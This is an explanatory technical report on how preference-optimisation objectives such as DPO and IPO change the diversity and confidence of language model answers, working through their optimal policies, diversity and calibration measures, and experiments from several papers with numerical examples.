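# How DPO, IPO and related objectives change the diversity and confidence of a language model's answers

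## What preference optimisation trains, and how diversity and confidence are measured

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. A person, or another model, picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the picked answer relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses the same comparisons but takes more work. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proposed one variant, identity preference optimisation (IPO), which changes the loss, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Models trained with these methods often give less varied answers, with more confidence, and researchers disagree about whether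 the cause is the objective, its lack of a bound, the course of training or the data.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and a sampler then draws one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the probability of a whole answer as the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Researchers call the resulting distribution over answers a policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

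Suppose a model has only four possible answers to the prompt "Suggest a name for a grey cat". Before preference training, it answers Ash 40% of the time, Smoke 30%, Misty 20% and Pebble 10%. All four are good names. How should these percentages change once people have said which names they like better?

### From comparisons to a loss

Each preference pair in the data is a prompt with two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. One of the datasets that Rafailov and colleagues used, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, contains 170,000 conversations that each end in such a pair. The labels depend on a preference probability p, which Azar and colleagues define as an average over people. If 80 out of 100 raters would pick the answer Ash over the answer Smoke, p is 0.8. The data don't include p itself, only labels, each of which is a random draw that favours Ash with probability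 0.8.

To get from pairs to a ranking of all answers, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer y a score r(y), also called its reward, and makes p depend only on the difference between two scores:

p(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give p = 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The assumption fails if most people prefer Ash to Smoke, Smoke to Misty and Misty to Ash, because no set of scores can reproduce those choices.

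RLHF uses these scores in two stages. Engineers first fit a reward model, a network that estimates r(y) from the pairs. They then adjust the policy π by reinforcement learning to make the following quantity as large as possible:

(average reward of answers drawn from π) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, the model as it stood before preference training, usually after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The KL term, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved away from it:

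KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over answers y drawn from π

This is the reverse KL because it averages over answers from the trained policy. It can stay small even when the policy stops giving an answer that the reference gives. If the cat-naming model stopped producing Pebble and spread that 10% over the other names in proportion, the reverse KL would be 0.105, while the forward KL, which averages over answers from the reference, would be infinite. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves diversity by preventing a collapse onto single high-reward answers.

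The weight τ controls the trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model, and a larger τ keeps the model closer to the reference. This report follows Azar and colleagues in using τ, for both DPO and IPO. Rafailov and colleagues call the same quantity β, as do many later papers. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the KL term by 1/β, so a larger β there lets the model move further from the reference. A setting of β = 0.1 therefore means τ = 0.1 in Rafailov's notation and τ = 10 in Chen and He's.

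The objective has an exact solution, and the proof is short. Divide the objective by τ and reverse its sign, so that the task becomes a minimisation. For one prompt, the quantity to minimise is the average, over answers drawn from π, of

log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − r(y)/τ

Now define a candidate policy by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r(y)/τ) and dividing by whatever constant Z makes the results add up to one:

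π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

Substituting this into the quantity above gives KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are equal. The minimum is therefore at π = π_opt. This result holds for a policy that can represent any distribution. A real network, however, has a limited set of parameters shared across all prompts, and it stops training after some number of steps.

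Suppose that Ash has a reward of 1 and the other three names have 0. The formula then gives these policies:

| | Reference | Optimum, τ = 1 | Optimum, τ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 40% | 64.4% | 97.3% |
| Smoke | 30% | 17.8% | 1.3% |
| Misty | 20% | 11.9% | 0.9% |
| Pebble | 10% | 5.9% | 0.4% |

Both optima use the same rewards and differ only in τ. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these rewards mean that 73% of people prefer Ash to any given rival. Smoke, Misty and Pebble have equal rewards, so they stay in their original ratio of 3 to 2 to 1, however small their total probability becomes.

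DPO reaches the same optimum without a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for the reward:

r(y) = τ · log(π_opt(y) / π_ref(y)) + τ · log Z

Computing Z would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless for real text. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only a difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference Z cancels. What remains depends on a single number, the margin h:

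h = log(π(chosen) / π(rejected)) − log(π_ref(chosen) / π_ref(rejected))

The margin h is the increase, relative to the reference model, in the log of the probability ratio of the chosen answer to the rejected one. It starts at zero. At h = 1 the probability ratio has grown by a factor of about 2.7, and at h = 4 by a factor of about 55. The table's two optima have these values of h as their margins of Ash over Smoke.

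With the margin in hand, the model's own probabilities imply a prediction of what people will choose, namely σ(τh). DPO fits that prediction to the labels by maximum likelihood, the usual method for a yes-or-no classifier:

DPO loss = −log σ(τh), averaged over the preference pairs

The DPO loss contains no reward model, and training does not sample new answers from the language model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that minimising this loss gives the same optimum as RLHF when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Azar and colleagues extend the equivalence to preferences that violate the Bradley-Terry model, provided some set of finite scores fits the data best.

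The margin h is a difference, so it doesn't determine the probability of either answer. A policy can reach h = 1 by raising the chosen answer's log-probability, by lowering the rejected one's, or by lowering both but the rejected one's by more, and the DPO loss is the same in each case.

### Measuring diversity

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads. It is the average of −log π(y) over answers drawn from π, and it is zero when one answer has all the probability and log n when n answers share it equally. The exponential of entropy gives an effective number of answers, which is easier to interpret. The reference policy for cat names has an entropy of 1.28, or 3.6 effective answers. The optimum has 2.7 effective answers at τ = 1 and 1.2 at τ = 0.25. This shift towards lower entropy is called sharpening.

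Real models have too many possible answers to list, so researchers measure a sample. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) draw 16 answers to each prompt, compute each measure on that set, and average over prompts. The result depends on the sampler's settings, especially temperature, which flattens or sharpens the token probabilities during sampling and is unrelated to τ. Diversity scores aren't very informative unless the models being compared were sampled with the same settings.

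Entropy over strings counts "Call her Ash" and "Name the cat Ash" as two different answers, even though they have the same content. One remedy is to label each answer by its meaning and compute the entropy of the labels. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) does this for stories that begin "Once upon a time", with labels for attributes such as location. High entropy on location means that the stories take place in many different settings.

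Distinct n-grams are a cruder measure that captures only variety in vocabulary. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and the simplest version of the measure divides the number of different n-grams in a set of answers by the total number. If the model answers "Call her Ash" twice, the set contains four two-word runs, two of them different, and scores 0.5. If one copy is replaced with "Name the cat Ash", all five runs are different and the score is 1, although the cat's name has not changed. Length also distorts the ratio, so Karouzos and colleagues use a corrected form, which divides the number of different n-grams by the number expected from equally many random draws from the model's vocabulary.

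Semantic diversity is meant to measure differences in meaning. A separate network turns each answer into an embedding, a vector positioned so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between all pairs of answers, so it is near 0 when the answers have similar meanings and near 1 when they have little in common. Karouzos and colleagues add a logical check, using a classifier to label each pair of answers as implication, contradiction or neither. This second score is 0 when the answers imply each other, 1 when they are neutral, and above 1 when contradictions outweigh implications. It can detect answers that take opposite sides on the same subject, which an embedding may place close together.

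The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), converts similarities into an effective number of different answers. To compute it for n answers, one builds a matrix of their pairwise similarities, divides it by n, and finds the eigenvalues. These are non-negative and add up to one, so they can be treated as probabilities, and the score is the exponential of their entropy. According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), the score is 1 when all samples are identical and n when they are fully dissimilar. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, so a similarity of 0.5 gives a score of 1.75 and a similarity of 0.9 gives 1.22. The score doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, but it is only as reliable as the embeddings used to compute the similarities.

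Some diversity is undesirable because it consists of mistakes, such as ten different wrong totals for the same sum. Where answers can be checked, Karouzos and colleagues compute semantic diversity twice, once over all answers and once over the correct ones, to distinguish fewer errors from less variety among correct answers.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so it measures whether variety in a model's answers is useful. For example, suppose one model solves each of two problems in half of its attempts, while another always solves one problem and never the other. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts per problem, the first model's pass@10 is 99.9%, while the second's is still 50% because its extra attempts only repeat its earlier answers.

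### Measuring confidence

Self-consistency also draws several answers, but it returns the most frequent one. Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced it for reasoning problems in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The vote counts only final answers and ignores the reasoning that led to them. It works when wrong answers are spread out. For example, a right answer with 40% of the probability wins easily if six wrong answers have 10% each, but loses if one wrong answer has the remaining 60%. The paper also proposes using the share of samples that agree as an estimate of how certain the model is.

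A confidence estimate is useful only if it matches how often the model is right, and this match is called calibration. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) defines a model as calibrated if, among all predictions to which it gives probability p, a share p are true. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this ideal. The standard method, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) credits to Naeini and colleagues, sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence. ECE is the average absolute gap between each bin's mean confidence and its accuracy, weighted by bin size. A model that answers every question with 95% confidence and gets 70% right has an ECE of 0.25. If it does this on only 600 of 1,000 questions, and has 60% confidence and 55% accuracy on the other 400,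 its ECE is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.17.

ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, its value depends on the choice of bins, and errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. A model that assigns every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has a perfect ECE of zero, even though its confidence does not help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

"Confidence" can refer to three different quantities. Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, such as the letter B in a multiple-choice test. Agreement is the share of independent samples that reach the same answer. Stated confidence is a phrase in the answer, such as "I am 95% sure", which the model generates like any other text.

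When a model reasons before it answers, its samples can disagree even though the final token in each has a very high probability. In one sample, the working leads to "so the total is", and the model puts 99% on 42. In another, an early mistake leads the model to put 99% on 36. Samples can also agree when each has a low probability, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Sixteen samples may all name Canberra as the capital of Australia, each in a different sentence that is improbable as an exact string.

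Stated confidence can also change on its own. Suppose that raters choose "It is definitely Canberra" over "Canberra, I think". Both answers name the same city, so the pair rewards a firmer tone and contains no information about which city is right. Training on many such pairs can make a model sound more certain without changing how often it names Canberra. Training can also concentrate the model's probability on one city without changing its tone. ECE can be computed from any of these quantities, and the result can depend on which one is used. If a model is right on 70% of questions, its samples agree 70% of the time on each question, and its answers express 95% certainty, then its ECE is 0 for agreement and 0.25 for stated confidence.

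## The view that the DPO objective itself concentrates probability

On this view, a model trained with DPO gives less varied answers because the policy that minimises the loss concentrates probability on few answers. A better optimiser would only bring the model closer to that policy. Most of the evidence is mathematical analysis of the optimal policy π_opt, and the few experiments with language models used reinforcement learning rather than DPO.

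### How the optimum amplifies a preference

Suppose that a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and that the reference policy gives each of them 50%. A share p of people prefer A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's reward exceeds B's by log(p/(1 − p)), and substituting this into the formula for π_opt gives

π_opt(A) / π_opt(B) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/τ)

The odds of A in the trained model are the odds of A among people, raised to the power 1/τ. This gives A the following probabilities at the optimum:

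| People who prefer A | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 52.0% | 59.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 69.2% | 98.3% |
| 80% | 80% | 94.1% | 99.9999% |

At τ = 1, a 60:40 preference stays 60:40. At τ = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, the odds of 1.5 become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the split is 98.3 to 1.7. An 80:20 preference becomes odds of about a million to one. Above τ = 1, the split becomes more even. At τ = 2, a model trained on an 80:20 preference for A answers A only two times in three.

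The amplified policy still predicts people's choices correctly. In the 60:40 case at τ = 0.1, the margin h is 4.05, so the predicted preference for A is σ(τh) = σ(0.405), or 60%. DPO fits this prediction to the labels and does not separately constrain how often the model gives each answer. A model can therefore fit the preference data perfectly and still give answer A 98.3% of the time.

The pull towards A comes from the reward term, because average reward is highest when all the probability is on the best answer, however small its lead. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of a 51:49 preference, where the optimal policy without a KL penalty never gives the answer that 49% of people prefer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same argument about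 reinforcement learning in general. It adds that the KL term only opposes the pressure from the reward term, so its weight needs careful tuning. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF with a KL penalty, and a small τ makes the KL term weak.

### Labels that look certain

If everyone prefers A to B, p is 1 and the odds p/(1 − p) are infinite. Azar and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry model then requires an infinite gap between the two rewards. No finite τ can offset an infinite gap, so the optimal policy gives B zero probability.

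The problem begins before p reaches 1, because log-odds magnify differences near certainty. Raising p from 50% to 60% increases the reward gap by 0.405, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.33%. In a lopsided comparison, a few more people preferring the winning answer can therefore change the policy as much as a clear shift in an even one.

Few real preferences are unanimous, but many look unanimous in the data because a pair with only one label has an observed preference of either 0% or 100%. Suppose that 80% of people prefer A to B. The label favours A 80% of the time, and the best fit then gives A all the probability. The other 20% of the time, the best fit gives all the probability to B, which most people like less. Even with three labels per pair, all three would favour A in 51% of cases.

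The same problem appears in the loss. For a single pair, −log σ(τh) keeps falling as the margin h grows, so no finite margin minimises it at any regularisation strength τ > 0. Changing τ only changes how large the margin is at a given loss. A loss of 0.01 requires τh = 4.6, which is a margin of 4.6 at τ = 1 and 46 at τ = 0.1.

Azar and colleagues showed this with a toy policy over three answers. The dataset had one label for each pair, with the first answer beating the other two and the second beating the third. They trained for 18,000 steps and repeated each run with ten random seeds. At every τ they tried, DPO moved all the probability to the first answer. DPO also pushes the probability of an answer that loses every comparison toward zero, because the training loss keeps falling as that probability shrinks. Azar and colleagues expect this second case to be much more common in real data,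 where there are many possible answers and few comparisons. They designed IPO to limit the margin.

Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF does better than DPO with the same labels because it trains a separate reward model. The rewards that best fit labels of 0% and 100% are infinite, but in practice the reward model underfits and its rewards stay finite. The KL term can then keep the policy close to the reference model in the second stage. DPO skips the reward model and loses this protection. The proof that DPO and RLHF share an optimum doesn't apply here, because it assumes that some set of finite rewards fits the data best.

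Underfitting only helps if τ is large enough. Suppose the reward model stops at a reward gap of 2, which means it predicts an 88% preference for A. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the RLHF optimum at τ = 1 also gives A 88%. At τ = 0.1, the odds in favor of A are e^20, or almost 500 million to one.

The argument from single labels is exact for a policy that can set every probability separately, as the toy policy could, but a language model uses the same parameters for all prompts. If 80 of 100 similar pairs favour the shorter answer and 20 favour the longer one, a model that treats the pairs alike fits them best by giving the shorter answer an 80% chance of being preferred, which needs only a finite margin. A model that memorises individual pairs has no such limit. The mathematics of the optimum doesn't show how much models memorise in practice, and Azar and colleagues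 note that engineers can stop training early.

### Preference collapse and preference matching

Whether a 98.3:1.7 split is a fault depends on what the model should do. If a question has one right answer, it is good for the model to concentrate probability on that answer. Xiao and colleagues are concerned with prompts on which people reasonably disagree. In their example, a restaurant chain asks a model whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish to its menu. A sensible decision depends on whether customers split 90:10 or 20:80, and a model that always names the majority's favourite doesn't show the chain how large the majority is.

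They call a policy preference matching if it gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). For two answers this means that the model's split equals the split among people. Standard RLHF has this property only if τ = 1 and the reference is uniform. With any other reference, the odds formula gains a factor:

π_opt(A) / π_opt(B) = (π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) · (p / (1 − p))^(1/τ)

Suppose the reference model answers A 90% of the time and B 10%, while 60% of people prefer B. At τ = 1, the odds of A after training are 9 × (0.4/0.6) = 6, so the trained model still answers A 86% of the time, even if the reward model is perfect. If the reference model never answers B, no finite reward can make the trained model answer B. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing KL with other divergences does not remove the reference model's influence.

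They call it preference collapse when a minority preference practically disappears. This can happen because the reference model heavily favors one answer or because τ is small. At τ = 0.1, they find that a preference above 70% becomes a probability above 99%. The odds formula gives a lower threshold of 61.3% when the reference model gives both answers equal probability.

Xiao and colleagues measured how lopsided real reference models are by generating two answers to each prompt and comparing their probabilities under two such models, based on Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B. One answer usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, whereas the reward models' preferences were spread more evenly between 0 and 1. Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length are responsible. If each token has a probability of 50%, an answer ten tokens longer is about a thousand times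 less probable.

This explanation weakens the link to minority opinions. A long answer can express the same opinion as a short one, and the probability of an opinion is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings. A ratio of a thousand between two strings is therefore weak evidence of how often the model would recommend the vegan dish.

The proposed remedy replaces the KL term with a function R of the answer's own probability, and the paper derives which R makes the optimum match preferences. For one prompt with k possible answers, the quantity to maximise is the sum of π_i · (r_i + R(π_i)), where the probabilities must add up to one. At the maximum, the derivative is the same for every answer:

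r_i + R(π_i) + π_i · R′(π_i) = constant

Preference matching means that r_i equals log π_i plus a constant. The two terms with R are together the derivative of π · R(π), so this derivative must equal −log π plus a constant. Integrating and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The constants don't affect the optimum, since C₁ has the same average under every policy and C₂/π always averages to k · C₂. The remaining term, −log π, averages to the entropy, so the new objective is average reward plus entropy with weight 1. Adding this entropy term is the same as applying a KL penalty with τ = 1 towards a reference that gives every possible string the same probability.

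Such a reference works badly for language because nearly all strings of tokens are nonsense. OPT-1.3B trained with the new objective reached a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 with standard RLHF. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical token probability, so a perplexity of 7 is roughly as uncertain as choosing among seven equally likely tokens. One sample output from Llama-2-7B was just the word "thank" repeated.

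Xiao and colleagues therefore use a conditional version, which applies the entropy term where the reference gives the text a probability of at least α and the ordinary comparison with the reference below that threshold. They trained Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B with reinforcement learning on a public set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, using thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Their main measure is the KL divergence between the model's relative probabilities for two answers to a prompt and the reward model's preference between them. It fell from 2.23 under standard RLHF to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B.

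Despite the better matching, the reported entropy was lower than in the corresponding standard run in all 18 settings, for example 0.79 instead of 1.05 in the Llama-2-7B run with the divergence of 1.57. These values are too small to describe whole answers of a hundred tokens or more, so they are probably averages per token. Answers in that run also grew from 108 to 254 tokens, so the entropy of whole answers may have risen. The experiment shows that the change brings the model closer to the reward model's preferences, but it is weak evidence that readers would see more variety. Xiao and colleagues leave a DPO version to future work.

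### When the optimum has a single peak

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) instead want every high-reward answer to have a high probability, and they call an optimum that meets this condition multimodal. For two answers with a 60:40 preference, the KL-regularised optimum generally gives neither the 60:40 split that Xiao and colleagues would want nor the even split that GX-Chen and colleagues would want if both answers are good enough.

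Their analysis uses the ratio between two answers at the optimum, in logarithms:

log(π_opt(y₁) / π_opt(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / τ

If the reference gives both answers the same probability, only the reward gap matters, and the ratio grows exponentially with it. At τ = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common value, a gap of 0.1 makes the better answer about 10^43 times more probable. This ratio applies to reinforcement learning with very weak regularisation. At τ = 0.1, the same gap gives a ratio of only 2.7.

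If the rewards are equal, the second term vanishes and the optimum keeps the reference's ratio at every τ. Correct answers usually have equal rewards in training on mathematics problems, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If the reference gives one correct solution 15 times as often as another, so does the optimum, and lowering τ makes wrong answers less likely without evening out the correct ones. The optimum therefore has one peak among the correct answers only if the reference already had one.

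In DPO, two answers have equal rewards when people are evenly split between them. But if the data contain only one label for that pair, one answer wins every recorded comparison, and the best fit is an infinite reward gap even though the true gap is zero.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, τ determines which answer is more probable. One simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues has two good regions. The reference favours the first by 1.9 in log-probability, but the second has the higher reward, 1.0 against 0.75. The two are equally probable at τ = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13, and the second is more probable at any lower value. Its share of their combined probability is 20% at τ = 0.5, 65% at τ = 0.1 and 96% at τ = 0.05. The optimum can therefore be diverse, but only if τ suits the particular pair, and a model has one τ for all prompts.

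GX-Chen and colleagues conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025) that weak regularisation and equal verifiable rewards tend to produce an optimum with a single peak, and they repeat this in the abstract of the 2026 conference version. Equal rewards have this effect only when the reference model gives the correct answers very different probabilities, as they state in the 2025 introduction.

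An experiment with Qwen2.5-3B also suggests that the optimum does not fully explain the concentration of probability. GX-Chen and colleagues trained the model to produce either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across several values of τ and several random seeds, all but one of the standard runs ended with the model giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. They prove that the optimum keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless the base model almost never produced 2, most runs became narrower than the optimum, and something in the training process must account for the difference.

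Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards. It picks the good answer z that the reference gives most often and assigns every other good answer y the reward

r(z) + τ · log(π_ref(z) / π_ref(y))

The bonus exactly cancels the reference model's bias, so all answers above a chosen quality threshold have the same probability at the optimum. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced the two numbers about equally often.

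On open-ended chat prompts, MARA raised one measure of diversity and lowered another. With Qwen3-1.7B, the number of functionally distinct answers was 4.01 before training and 3.88 after RLOO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With MARA, which alters the rewards, it was 4.14 or 4.62, depending on the type of KL penalty. Semantic diversity, measured with embeddings, fell from 0.220 to 0.192 with RLOO and to 0.186 or 0.193 with MARA.

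### Why "mode-seeking" does not settle the matter

A popular explanation for lost diversity is that reverse KL "seeks modes". The phrase comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one, such as a curve with one hump to a target with two. Reverse KL heavily penalises putting probability where the target has almost none, so the best fit sits on one hump and misses the other. Forward KL penalises putting too little probability where the target has some, so the best fit stretches across both humps and the valley between them.

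There is a choice between one hump and two only because the fitted curve is too simple to match both. GX-Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with a distribution that could set each probability independently, and both divergences recovered both humps. Maximising the RLHF objective is equivalent to minimising KL(π ‖ π_opt), so if π_opt has two equal peaks, the best policy has them too. The rewards, the reference model and τ determine the number of peaks. Mode-seeking could still matter if the network cannot represent π_opt or training stops short of it, but the cause would then be a limit of the network or its training.

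Replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward one changes the optimum to τ · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to one. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this optimum can also have a single peak, and they conclude that coverage depends mainly on τ, the rewards and the reference. The type of KL still strongly affects the probability of unpopular answers. With an even reference and τ = 0.1, the forward penalty turns a 60:40 preference into 89:11 and an 80:20 preference into 96.5:3.5. Under the reverse penalty, the less popular answer in the 80:20 case gets a probability of about one in a million.

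### The reply from full support

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) argue in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* that a KL-regularised policy can't collapse at all. Their argument concerns models that generate and check steps of mathematical reasoning, but it applies equally to DPO, which has the same optimum. The formula for π_opt multiplies each reference probability by exp(r(y)/τ), which is positive for any finite reward, so every answer that the reference model allows keeps a probability above zero.

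This is correct, but a probability above zero can be too small to matter. In the 80:20 example at τ = 0.1, the chance of seeing B at least once in 16 sampled answers is about 1 in 65,000. In the 60:40 example the chance is 24%, and the effective number of answers drops from 1.96 to 1.09. Any sample-based measure of diversity would show a severe loss in both cases, although both policies have full support.

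The reply also assumes that rewards are finite. With one label per pair, the best-fitting rewards are infinite, and the rejected answer's probability can fall arbitrarily close to zero. A real training run stops before that probability reaches zero, but how much remains depends on when the run stops rather than on a balance between reward and KL.

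## The view that a bounded objective such as IPO prevents the concentration

In DPO, a unanimous preference produces an infinite reward gap, which no KL penalty can offset. Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds in DPO's objective, which IPO replaces with a quantity that cannot exceed 1. At IPO's optimum, every answer that the reference model can give provably keeps some probability, and τ controls how much. This does not guarantee variety, because at τ = 0.1 IPO can still put 99% of the probability on one of two answers that the reference model gives equally often.

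### From a general objective to the IPO loss

Azar and colleagues start from a family of objectives that they call ΨPO, or Ψ-preference optimisation. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is

(average of Ψ(p(y preferred to y′))) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is sampled from the policy π being trained, and y′ is sampled from a fixed distribution μ, the source of the answers that people compared. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function, and it determines how much an extra percentage point of preference counts.

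If Ψ is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and the Bradley-Terry model holds, then Ψ equals the reward difference r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a term that does not depend on y. Subtracting that term does not change which policy is best, so this choice of Ψ has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO.

IPO uses the identity function, Ψ(p) = p, which gives the method its name. The average over y′ is then a win rate w(y), the share of comparisons that y wins against answers from μ. Since w(y) takes the place of the reward, the formula for the RLHF optimum carries over:

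π_IPO(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(w(y)/τ) / Z

This formula does not need the Bradley-Terry model, because every answer has a win rate even when preferences are circular. It does depend on μ, because Ash has a higher win rate when the data mostly compare it with unpopular names than when they mostly compare it with popular ones. Chen and colleagues point out that the formula separates the effect of this sampling from the effect of the reference, which makes IPO convenient for studying what happens when a model's own answers become its next training data.

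For any two answers, the margin at the optimum is

h = (w(y) − w(y′)) / τ

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so no margin can exceed 1/τ. At τ = 1, training can change the ratio between two answers' probabilities by a factor of at most about 2.7. The limit rises to about 22,000 at τ = 0.1 and about 10^43 at τ = 0.01, so the bound soon becomes too loose to prevent concentration as τ decreases.

Azar and colleagues wanted to train directly on preference pairs, as DPO does, rather than estimate the win rates with a separate model and then apply reinforcement learning. They turned the equation for h into a squared error and averaged it over pairs. The data contain a label for each pair, 1 if y won and 0 if it lost, but no win rates. Azar and colleagues prove that replacing the difference w(y) − w(y′) with this label does not change the optimum. The replacement would be wrong for a single pair, because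 a label gives the result against one opponent and a win rate averages over all of them. It works on average because h is the difference between a term for y and a term for y′. When both answers are drawn independently from μ, averaging over opponents turns the labels into win rates.

Each comparison enters the loss twice, once in each order. With the chosen answer first, the label is 1 and the error is h − 1/τ. With the rejected answer first, the label is 0, the margin changes sign and the error is −h. The average of the two squares is

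½ · [(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²)

The last term is a constant, which leaves

IPO loss = (h − 1/(2τ))², averaged over the preference pairs

For a pair with a single label, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin h grows, so no finite margin minimizes it. The IPO loss is a parabola with its minimum at h = 1/(2τ), which is 5 at τ = 0.1. Above that margin the loss rises, so further training lowers the margin. At the same τ, a margin of 46 gives a DPO loss of 0.01 and an IPO loss of 1,681.

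Azar and colleagues also prove that the IPO loss has only one minimum, provided that μ and the reference can produce exactly the same answers. The loss is quadratic in the logits, the unnormalised log-probabilities of the answers. The only change to the logits that never affects the loss is adding the same number to all of them, which leaves the policy unchanged. If μ omits some answers, infinitely many policies minimise the loss, because it does not fix the probability of the missing answers. Preference data for a language model omit nearly all possible answers, so in practice the IPO loss, like the DPO loss, constrains ratios but not absolute probabilities.

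### The experiments with three and four answers

In the toy problem from the previous section, answer a beats b and c, and b beats c, with one label for each pair. IPO's target for all three margins is 1/(2τ), but they cannot all reach it, because the margin of a over c is the sum of the other two. The best compromise is 1/(3τ) for a over b, 1/(3τ) for b over c and 2/(3τ) for a over c. The closed form gives the same result. Counting a comparison of an answer with itself as half a win, the win rates are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6. With a uniform reference, the optimal policies are:

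| | Reference | IPO, τ = 1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 | DPO, any τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 33.3% | 44.8% | 96.4% | 100% |
| b | 33.3% | 32.1% | 3.4% | 0% |
| c | 33.3% | 23.0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Effective number of answers | 3 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 1 |

When Azar and colleagues trained with both losses on this dataset, IPO stayed near the reference if τ was large, whereas DPO ended up choosing only *a* at every τ. They adjusted the three logits directly, without a neural network, so the runs confirm the mathematics but provide little evidence about language models.

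Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, adapted the experiment to preferences that correspond to a 60:30:10 split. At τ = 0.00001, both DPO and IPO put all the probability on the first answer. They prove that, in general, both optima move to the single most preferred answer as τ approaches zero. IPO has an advantage when τ is large, because with one label per pair, raising τ moves IPO's optimum back to the reference but not DPO's.

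A second three-answer experiment by Azar and colleagues includes an answer, c, that never wins. They report that DPO drives the probability of c to zero at every τ, while IPO lowers it gradually as τ falls. The dataset in the paper cannot produce this result, because it has only two preference pairs, a over b and b over a, and neither includes c. Under both losses, the optimum keeps a and b in their reference ratio, and neither loss pushes the probability of c up or down. A run that starts at the reference would stay there, apart from sampling noise. The preprint, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), has the same two pairs.

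The list of labels is probably incomplete. If it also included b over c, DPO would reduce the probability of c to zero at any τ, while IPO would leave it at 23% for τ = 1 and 0.3% for τ = 0.1. The claim about answers that never win follows from the DPO and IPO loss functions, so a misprint in the list would not undermine it.

The conference version adds an experiment with four answers, three of which beat one another in a cycle. The first answer beats the second 99% of the time, the second beats the third 75% of the time, and the third beats the first 75% of the time. The fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1 IPO favours the fourth answer and DPO favours the first, which they attribute to the 99% comparison.

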